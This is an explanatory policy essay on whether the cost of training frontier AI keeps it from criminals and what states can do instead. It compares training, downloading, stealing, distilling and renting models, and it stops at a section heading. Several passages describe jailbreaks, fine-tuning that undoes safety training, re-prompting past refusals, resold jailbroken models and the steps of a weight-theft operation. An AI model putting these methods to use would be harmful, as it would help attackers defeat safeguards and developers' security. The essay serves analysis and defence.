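# Does the cost of building frontier AI keep it from criminals, and what do states change?

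## Building, obtaining and running a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time. Building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few people expect a criminal group to raise that much, so some infer that the worst misuse of AI is beyond criminals. Others answer that states can pay, and that criminals can obtain a model built by a state or a company without paying to build it themselves.

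### How a model comes to exist

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of the connections between these units. The weights often start out random, and training is the computation that makes them useful. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next error smaller.

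Building a frontier model requires several scarce resources at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with feedback that rewards good answers, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Money alone is not enough, because a builder must also find someone willing to sell the chips and engineers able to run a project of that size.

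A developer pays for training once, before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs money at every use, but far less than training. In its mid-2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, from the US developer Anthropic. AISI estimated that the same amount of work would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. Someone who wants a model's best work thousands of times would still face a substantial bill, because newer models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses computing power.

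The gap between building and using a model matters so much because the weights are a file. For the largest models the file runs to terabytes, but copying it takes only storage and data transfer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, judged the weights most worth guarding because they embody the chips, data and research that went into training, and anyone with a copy can skip all of that. Beyond the weights, the holder needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its network), which a thief might work out from the weights.

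The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of extra training on a small set of examples. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and describes fine-tuning as relatively inexpensive. The smallest models run on an ordinary laptop, but the most capable still need specialised hardware.

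### Open and closed release

Once a model is finished, its developer decides who gets the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on servers it controls, and everyone else sends requests through a chat page or a programming interface. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers don't release the training data and code needed to repeat the training.

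Some arrangements fall between open and closed. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights, and some release a model in steps. The Chinese developer Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once thousands of people have saved copies. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does little to stop determined ones.

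Releasing a model's weights also removes some of its safeguards, which are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block harmful use. Many safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, logs that staff can search for abuse, and the power to ban accounts. These work only while the developer runs the model, so they are lost when users run it themselves. Refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, still affects the released model. But it works by setting the values of the weights, and more training can change those values.

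*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, collects research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. An attacker can get the model to write these examples by prompting it well. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but researchers have defeated the best methods for doing this by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training lasts better because a user cannot recover what the model never learned, although the user can still supply the missing material when using the model. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times to get past the refusal.

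Tse and colleagues point out that once one competent team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, people without that skill can download and run it. The think tank CFG counts thousands of these "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Closed models are not fully secure either. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading systems at a high rate, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it is meant to refuse. But the developer of a closed model can detect some of these attacks, fix the weakness for every user at once and block the attacker.

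### Five routes to a model

Someone who wants to use a frontier model can train it, download it, steal its weights, distil it or rent access to it. Only training requires the user to pay the full cost of creating the model. With the other four, someone else has already paid most or all of that cost, and the user's remaining burden differs in kind as well as amount.

Training a frontier model takes money, chips, data and scarce staff before it produces anything useful. Training is lawful, so a company or government has little reason to hide it, but a criminal group would also have to buy or lease computing on an industrial scale without attracting questions. Better training methods can lower the price. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that such methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model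 performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They can leak through conversations or former employees. A rival who learns them still has to train a model, but needs fewer chips.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training, which its developer has paid, but still needs hardware and skill. The skill required depends on the aim. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who run a model unmodified with published jailbreaks; skilled developers, who can fine-tune it on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain and re-engineer the whole model; and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They expect misuse of the largest open models to concentrate among the better-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing. This limits users who rely on their own hardware, but people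 can also run downloaded weights on rented cloud machines, as Bengio and colleagues note. The risk of detection is very low because the developer cannot see what anyone does with a copy.

A criminal who steals a closed model ends up in a similar position to one who obtains an open model. The thief avoids the cost of training but has to pay for a break-in. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed entry. Experts RAND consulted judged that eight of them are probably feasible only for states. The size of the file helps the defender, because moving terabytes out of a company is easier to spot than moving a password. Theft harms the developer and may also harm the public, because the developer can't monitor how stolen weights are used. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

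Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains part of the teacher's ability without anyone needing access to the teacher's weights. The method is common and has many legitimate uses. It can also be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for one fine-tuning run of this sort at DeepSeek, but that figure excludes the student's pre-training. A distiller must start with a capable student, either trained from scratch or, often, downloaded. Distillation also requires engineering skill and a large number of queries to the teacher, which the teacher's owner could notice.

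Renting access is the easiest way to use a frontier model. The user pays a fee, needs no chips and gets the strongest models that companies sell, with the developer's safeguards still in place. A dishonest customer must also get past identity checks, avoid a ban and get the model to comply, and risks detection for as long as the use lasts. Criminals can buy help with the identity checks. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly cybercrime review by the EU police agency Europol, describes a network that rented out phone numbers on 40,000 SIM cards, which customers used to open more than 49 million online accounts. Europol links those accounts to phishing and other crimes, not to AI services, but many services use the same phone-number check. A criminal who uses a stolen account avoids the fee, which is charged to the account's owner.

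| Route | Money and chips | Skill | Risk of detection | Who pays for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Very high, all in advance | Very high | Slight for a lawful builder, serious for a criminal one | The user |
| Download | Hardware for inference, owned or rented | Low to run, higher to modify | Very low | The developer |
| Steal the weights | A break-in, then hardware for inference | Very high | High during the theft, low afterwards | The victim |
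| Distil | Fees for queries, some chips for training | High | Moderate, through the pattern of queries | The teacher's developer, and often the student's |
| Rent | A fee for each use | Low, higher to evade safeguards | Lasts as long as the use | The developer, who recovers it from customers |

### From lone offenders to leading cyber powers

Which of these routes a person or group can take depends on their resources. RAND devised a five-level scale for attackers who might try to steal weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full. The first level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is an organised criminal group of about ten experienced people, with several months, up to $1 million and their own attack infrastructure. The fourth is a group of a hundred specialists with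 a year and up to $10 million, who can call on a state for legal cover and intercepted communications. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states rank highest, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

These budgets are for a single operation, so a syndicate at the third level may own far more than $1 million. The scale also ranks attackers by how hard they are to defend against, so a disgruntled senior researcher with little money but a valid pass is at the same level as crime syndicates and well-funded terrorist groups.

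State-linked groups fall between criminal groups, which work for profit with no state behind them, and a state's own hackers. A state tolerates, hires or protects these groups without fully directing them. The Annual Review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has described the "state-aligned" among them as a new class of adversary. Published rankings differ on where to draw the line between criminals and states. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, puts organised cybercrime groups in the middle of three tiers, alongside capable states and companies that sell hacking tools to governments. RAND places the best-known criminal groups one level below the leading state-sponsored ones, but treats its levels as thresholds along a continuum rather than as distinct kinds of group.

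The line between criminal groups and governments is unclear mainly because they do business with each other. According to Europol, governments that want to harm a rival without open conflict increasingly use criminal networks as proxies for intrusions, ransomware and attacks that flood websites with traffic. Such a government is "simply another customer" in the market where criminals sell one another tools and services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals* (2025) covers an earlier Europol assessment that names Russia among those involved. Whether a group is criminal or part of a government is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with AI. A gang working for a government may have funding, protection or tools it could not afford on its own, and a government can act through people who look like ordinary thieves.

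In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the investment, data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations. It judged that most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open models. The forecast supports the view that only well-funded actors can build frontier models, but it leaves open how much harm others can do with models they did not build.

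## The case that cost keeps criminals out

People who think that cost protects the public from criminal use of frontier AI rarely spell out the reasoning. In full, it needs four premises:

1. The gravest misuse of AI requires a frontier model.
2. Anyone who wants a frontier model has to train it.
3. Training one takes more money, chips and talent than a criminal group can gather unnoticed.
4. Those who can pay for training will not pass the model on.

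If all four hold, the gravest misuse is out of criminals' reach.

Taken literally, premise 2 is false, because people can also download, steal, distil or rent a model. A defender would have to reply that none of these routes works for the strongest models, because their owners keep them to themselves. Premise 2 then depends on premise 4, and "passing on" a model has to include having it stolen as well as publishing or selling it.

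### Who accepts which premise

The full argument has no prominent defender, but several writers rely on parts of it, including some who work on compute governance, the study of how governments can steer AI through the chips and data centres it needs. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect dangerous abilities to appear first in models trained by whoever spends most on computing, with exceptions such as specialised biology models, which may need little computing. But they reject the conclusion that cost keeps criminals out, because they expect the same abilities to spread as training gets cheaper, even if the leading developers restrict access.

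In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium and want states to keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The comparison fits best if a group without chips also has no AI. But the three also want developers to guard their model weights against theft, and they warn that open-weight models add to the danger, so they don't take premise 4 for granted.

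*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the few firms that can afford to build frontier AI, instead of regulating particular models. The law might identify these firms by their yearly spending on research or computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of US firms producing them at five to ten. Yet they also doubt that a model's training cost is a good guide to its danger, citing o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics. If a cheap model can do that, premise 1 is weaker than it looks, although OpenAI was already one of the few firms at the frontier.

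The question came up again in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* suggests that states with a lot of computing power could train and run their own specialised systems, an advantage that depends on resources. The think tank CEPA also ranks attackers partly by resources, placing a few leading cyber powers first, advanced criminals second and everyone else last. But it judges that these criminals, mostly Russian-speaking ransomware groups, can probably already match some of what the leading powers do. AI would mainly lower their costs and let them operate at larger scale. That also counts against premise 1, since a group can do grave harm with skills it already has.

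Cybersecurity researchers quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) come closest to saying that cost keeps criminals out. They said high costs, restricted access and little incentive to change tactics had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, but that those barriers were starting to fall.

### What a frontier model costs to train

One of the most detailed recent estimates of training cost is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million chip-hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the total is about $490 million. Epoch reached the same figure by a second method, adding the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run.

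Chips account for nearly all of that sum. Epoch estimates 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would have cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total. The estimated total excludes salaries, and it is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements from xAI.

Newer models may have cost more, but developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to estimate their cost. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Some forecasts were much higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting runs of close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion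 within two more years.

The fullest cost breakdown that covers staff is older. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same research, covers four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Unlike the Grok 4 estimate, its estimate includes experiments as well as the final run. Hardware made up 47 to 67% of the cost of development, research staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%.

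More recent figures come from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI calculates from those disclosures that staff accounted for 15% of MiniMax's total spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half. Computing for research and development accounted for 45% and 59%, respectively. The totals include the cost of serving customers, so these shares are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures.

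The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and models that were never released. Final runs accounted for about 12% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A newcomer could skip some experiments by learning from others' results, but Denain and Wu found only weak evidence that companies behind the frontier save money this way.

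Staying at the frontier costs far more than reaching it once. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A criminal group wouldn't need to match these sums, because much of that computing serves paying customers and the group would need only one good model. Its costs would be closer to those of a single training run and the research behind it, between $500 million and several billion dollars.

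### What criminal groups earn

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments worldwide in 2023, a record, and about $814 million in 2024. The 2024 total would have more than covered Grok 4's final training run, but it is gross income split among dozens of competing groups.

A single criminal group can spend much less. LockBit, for several years among the most active ransomware groups, rented its software to "affiliates", who carried out the break-ins and kept most of each ransom. When US prosecutors charged its alleged leader in May 2024, they alleged that LockBit attacks had brought in at least $500 million in ransoms since the group began in 2019, and that he had received at least $100 million of that. If he had saved every dollar, $100 million would have covered about a fifth of Grok 4's final training run and none of the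 research. That is also about 2% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

Online fraud brings in far more. In Southeast Asia, criminal companies run scam centres, guarded compounds where workers, many of them victims of trafficking, trick strangers into fake romances and investments. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that scam centres in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar steal about $43.8 billion a year. That is close to what Anthropic now spends on computing each year, but the estimate is rough and again covers a whole industry. The operators also have to pay for buildings, guards, recruiters, money launderers and bribes before they have anything left to invest.

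One case does show a single organisation with enough money to build frontier AI. In October 2025, US prosecutors moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, from Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. They accused him of running scam compounds behind businesses that included property and banking. On paper, that fortune would have paid for Grok 4's final training run about thirty times over, or for three years of OpenAI's research computing at its 2024 rate of spending.

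| Sum | What it measures | Multiple of Grok 4's final run |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | Alleged share of LockBit's leader, 2019 to 2024 | 0.2 |
| $490 million | Grok 4's final training run | 1 |
| $814 million | All traced ransomware payments, 2024 | 1.7 |
| $5 billion | OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | 10 |
| Nearly $10 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | 20 |
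| $15 billion | Bitcoin in the Prince Group case, 2025 | 31 |
| $43.8 billion | Estimated yearly takings of scam centres in three countries | 89 |

Ransomware groups could not come close to affording a frontier model, and probably almost no other criminal group could afford one either. The Prince Group is an exception if the charges are true, so the claim that no criminal could afford one is too strong. But the $15 billion overstates what the group could have invested. Much of it came from the rise in bitcoin's price, and the coins were already in US custody when prosecutors announced the case. A criminal who saves up for a project of this size also has to keep the savings from police and other thieves.

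### The DeepSeek figure

In January 2025, many people concluded that frontier training had become cheap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported a training cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model, which performed about as well as some leading American models. At that price, a successful ransomware group could have paid for the training with a few ransoms.

In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million cost of training V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so the work took just under two months. DeepSeek acknowledged in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips, which DeepSeek owned. It didn't cover R1, the reasoning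 model that attracted most of the attention. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and later put the cost of that step at $294,000.

The V3 figure is still roughly comparable to Epoch's $490 million for Grok 4, which also leaves out salaries and earlier research. V3 took about a ninetieth of the chip-hours that Grok 4 did, though it was an older and weaker model.

The omissions matter more to someone starting from nothing, who would have to pay for an organisation able to carry out the training run as well as for the run itself. If V3's final run made up the same share of research computing as the runs that Denain and Wu studied, the whole programme would have used between $25 million and $58 million of computing. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's real share is unknown. Z.ai's accounts show a similar gap. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that its final runs cost about $27 million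 over roughly a year, but Epoch AI puts the company's total spending at $312 million in the first half of 2025 alone.

DeepSeek's figure therefore weakens premise 3 for models somewhat behind the frontier. A few of the richest criminal groups could probably afford to build one. But they would have had little reason to build their own version of V3, because DeepSeek published its weights and anyone could download them for free.

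### Obstacles other than money

Even a group with half a billion dollars in cash would need more than 100,000 H100s running day and night to fit Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours into 100 days. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity used, those chips and the equipment around them would draw about 130 megawatts on average.

A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI counted only five labs at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and Musk's xAI. A newcomer ordering chips on their scale would attract the attention of suppliers, competitors and journalists, and probably of intelligence agencies.

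The chips also need a data centre, which requires a large power connection, permits and an experienced builder. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that these are scarce enough that Anthropic is spreading its new data centres over five sites and several developers. Each of these requirements involves a utility, a local authority or a contractor who will want to know who the customer is.

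The same study shows that frontier developers pay for part of this with borrowed money. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it, secured by the chips, the buildings and long leases that Anthropic had promised to pay. Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. A criminal group has no audited revenue to show a lender and no large company to cover the lender's losses. It would have to launder its money and then pay cash for what a lawful company can buy largely on credit. Comparing a gang's income with a developer's spending therefore makes the gang look closer to affording frontier AI than it is.

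Criminals could avoid the building work by renting chips from a cloud company. Because training is lawful, a front company posing as an AI start-up could sign the contract, but it would be hard to keep up the disguise for months as one of the cloud company's largest customers. Staff would have reason to ask where an unknown start-up had found hundreds of millions of dollars. A conglomerate like the Prince Group, with lawful businesses and powerful friends, would have a better chance than a ransomware group.

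Hiring may be harder still. Few people have run a training job of this size, and most of them work for a small number of companies that pay extremely well. The staff costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated include equity, or company shares, which are worth having because employees can expect to sell them openly one day. A criminal group can't offer that. It could lie to the people it hired about who they were working for, but experienced researchers would probably wonder why their employer had no investors, product or plans to publish.

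Even a group that could overcome all of this would have little reason to try. Most profit-seeking crime pays back quickly. A ransomware attack can bring in money within weeks, whereas a frontier model requires a long period of research and then months of training, and the effort might fail. Even a successful model would lose much of its advantage as better ones came out. Police could also seize the computers, or a rival could copy the weights.

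Cybercriminals are also used to buying what they need. The Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, says they have tended to specialise in one phase of an attack. Some break into networks and sell the access, while others write malware or steal data. A group that buys network access from one supplier and malware from another has no obvious reason to make its own AI model.

### Training a model and using one

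The products that criminals sell to each other fit this pattern. The security company ThreatDown (2026) examined the "criminal AI" on sale online and found that most of it depends on other people's models. Some sellers rename a mainstream model and add a jailbreak to get past its safeguards, and others resell access. ThreatDown has a commercial interest in making the market look threatening, but this finding makes the sellers look less impressive. WormGPT, one of the earliest and best-known of these products, is now advertised as a tool for "ethical hacking".

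This is good evidence for premise 3. If criminal groups were training their own powerful models, there would be less demand for disguised versions of ordinary ones. But the same evidence counts against premise 2, because the buyers are using AI that they did not train. A security analyst at the company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take more expertise and computing power to run. Two of the companies that spend the most on training make Claude and ChatGPT, and criminals who can get past the safeguards can use them for the price of a subscription.

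The groups that gain most from AI may also have far less money than the richest. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced attackers, such as the ransomware group Akira, are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. These attackers know enough to check and use what a model produces, but previously lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale AI allows. Such a group could never pay for a frontier training run, but that is almost no guide to what it can do with a model somebody else has paid for.

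Premise 3 therefore supports only the claim that criminal groups do not train frontier models and are very unlikely to start. The conclusion is about whether criminals can use such models. For it to hold, the models' owners would also have to keep criminals from using them through a service, and keep the weights from leaking, for as long as the models remained dangerous.

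## The case that states can build or take what criminals cannot

Governments face few of the obstacles that keep criminal groups from training a frontier model. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost about $490 million, which equals about five hours of that spending. All of OpenAI's research computing for 2024 cost as much as a little over two days of it. RAND cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, enough to pay for the Grok 4 run seven times.

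A state can also provide things that a gang could not buy with the same money. It can direct a domestic manufacturer's chips to a favoured project, approve a power line and build a data centre under its own name. It can keep the work secret by law, so it needs no front company, and the researchers it hires can know who employs them. It can also wait longer for results, because nobody expects an intelligence agency to earn back its costs. RAND notes that most of the best-resourced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

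Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Companies build the strongest models in both the United States and China, and few of their researchers would find a government salary attractive. A government that wanted a frontier model would probably commission one or take a copy from a company on its own territory. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

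But the counter-case holds if just one hostile government can obtain a frontier model by some route, even if governments aren't good at AI research. Which routes are open depends heavily on the government.

### Who could train one now

Only the United States and China clearly could build frontier AI. Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes them as "far ahead of everyone else". The database covers models that outsiders know about, so it would not include a secret government project.

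China trails the US in frontier AI, but not by much. *Two Loops* (2026), by USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that greater computing power keeps the best closed US models slightly ahead, but that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it did worse than older US models on hacking and software engineering tasks. CAISI also found a growing number of Chinese companies working at that standard, so China's ability to train strong models doesn't depend on a single laboratory.

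Estimates of China's computing power depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest US cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the share at about an eighth.

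Even the lower figure, 5%, is equivalent to about a million H100s, based on the world total of about 20 million that ChinaTalk uses. Working on one job without a break, a million H100s would finish Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours of training in about ten days. No country could pool all its chips like that, since they sit in different buildings and serve other customers, but a tenth of them would finish in a little over three months. China's shortage probably does more to limit how many experiments its developers can run and how many customers they can serve than to prevent a single training run of that size.

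### What chip export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China's own factories have not filled the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's in computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

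Chinese companies have got round the controls mainly by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would have taken roughly that many H100s, although some of the smuggled chips were an older and slower type. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, sells Chinese customers computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

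On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at both practices. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify the end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will face extra licensing requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department is also restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. Much of the rule's effect will depend on whether data-centre owners are able and willing to find out who their customers really are.

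The export controls have therefore made frontier training harder for China without preventing it. They are a bigger obstacle for countries that have no equivalent of Huawei and fewer companies able to rent computing power abroad.

### Who would have to build smaller, or borrow

Several other states could train a weaker model. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, and Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. Neither model was at the frontier. A state with a modest number of chips could also download a stronger model and train it further on its own material, such as stolen source code or records of past break-ins. The result might be more useful for hacking than a general model the state built itself.

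Russia, Iran and North Korea would more likely download, steal or borrow a model than build their own. This judgement rests on their circumstances, because reliable public figures for their computing power are scarce. US controls bar all three from buying the best chips, and none is home to a leading AI developer. Russia doesn't lack the money, and North Korea may not either. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. The FBI blamed the country for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to pay for Grok 4's final training run three times. But North Korea cannot openly order 100,000 chips, and it would struggle to power them.

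In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would pose a greater cyber risk than they had expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may rapidly catch up with US abilities. To catch up, Russia, Iran and North Korea would almost certainly have to use a model that somebody else had trained.

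### State-trained models for hacking

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that data was the main thing a state could add. It said AI might write malware that could evade the security filters of the time, but only if trained on good examples of working exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had collected enough malware to train such an AI. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of roughly 40 to 50%. The agency expected the most advanced uses of AI to be limited to groups with data, money and expertise, and thought such uses were unlikely before 2025.

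By May 2025, NCSC's emphasis had moved from writing malware to finding flaws. The agency thought it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers discover zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. It meant attackers able to fine-tune existing models or build "sovereign AI systems" for the purpose. More states could do this than the 2024 assessment implied, because fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer resources than training one on a national stockpile of malware. The agency also thought that releasing capable open models would make it easier to build similar models and specialised tools.

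Later events suggest that the 2024 assessment put too much weight on secret data. Claude Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but it is a general-purpose model from a private company.

The documented cases of states training AI models are much more modest than a sovereign hacking system. In July 2026, MyJoyOnline carried a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, many from researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In one, members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. In another, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones. These are small models for narrow jobs, and several borrow from US models. Published papers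 would not reveal a large secret programme, but they show that military researchers chose to adapt existing models when they could.

### How a state could steal the weights

RAND sorts its 38 methods of attack into nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real operation usually chains methods from several of them.

Attackers trying to steal a model's weights might first get into the company's network through a stolen password, outdated software or a bribed employee. One person's laptop seldom gives direct access to the weights, so they would next take over accounts with wider permissions or look for a copy that researchers have left less well guarded. They would then have to get past the controls on the weights themselves, such as an interface that lets staff run the model but not copy it. After that, they would have to move terabytes of data out of the company without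 setting off an alarm, which takes longer if the company limits how fast data can leave. Once they had the weights, they would need only the chips to run the model.

RAND defines five security levels for developers, one for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
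| 1 | Amateurs, spending up to $1,000 | Access controls, multi-factor login, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, up to $1 million | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
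| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about the top of the scale. It defines each of the first four levels as security that would "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but says only that one could plausibly claim a level 5 system would stop most of its intended attackers. In 2024 it considered level 5 unachievable with the technology then available. The experts it consulted agreed fairly well about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

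Persistence also favours states. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out operations of the fourth class more than 100 times a year. If a laboratory's defences would defeat 95% of such attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who detects one will tighten security before the next, but a state can keep trying after many failures, which a gang usually can't.

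The difference between states and criminals is easiest to see in the theft of model weights. A laboratory at security level 3 would probably keep out a crime syndicate, but RAND would not expect it to withstand a leading intelligence agency.

### How secure the laboratories are

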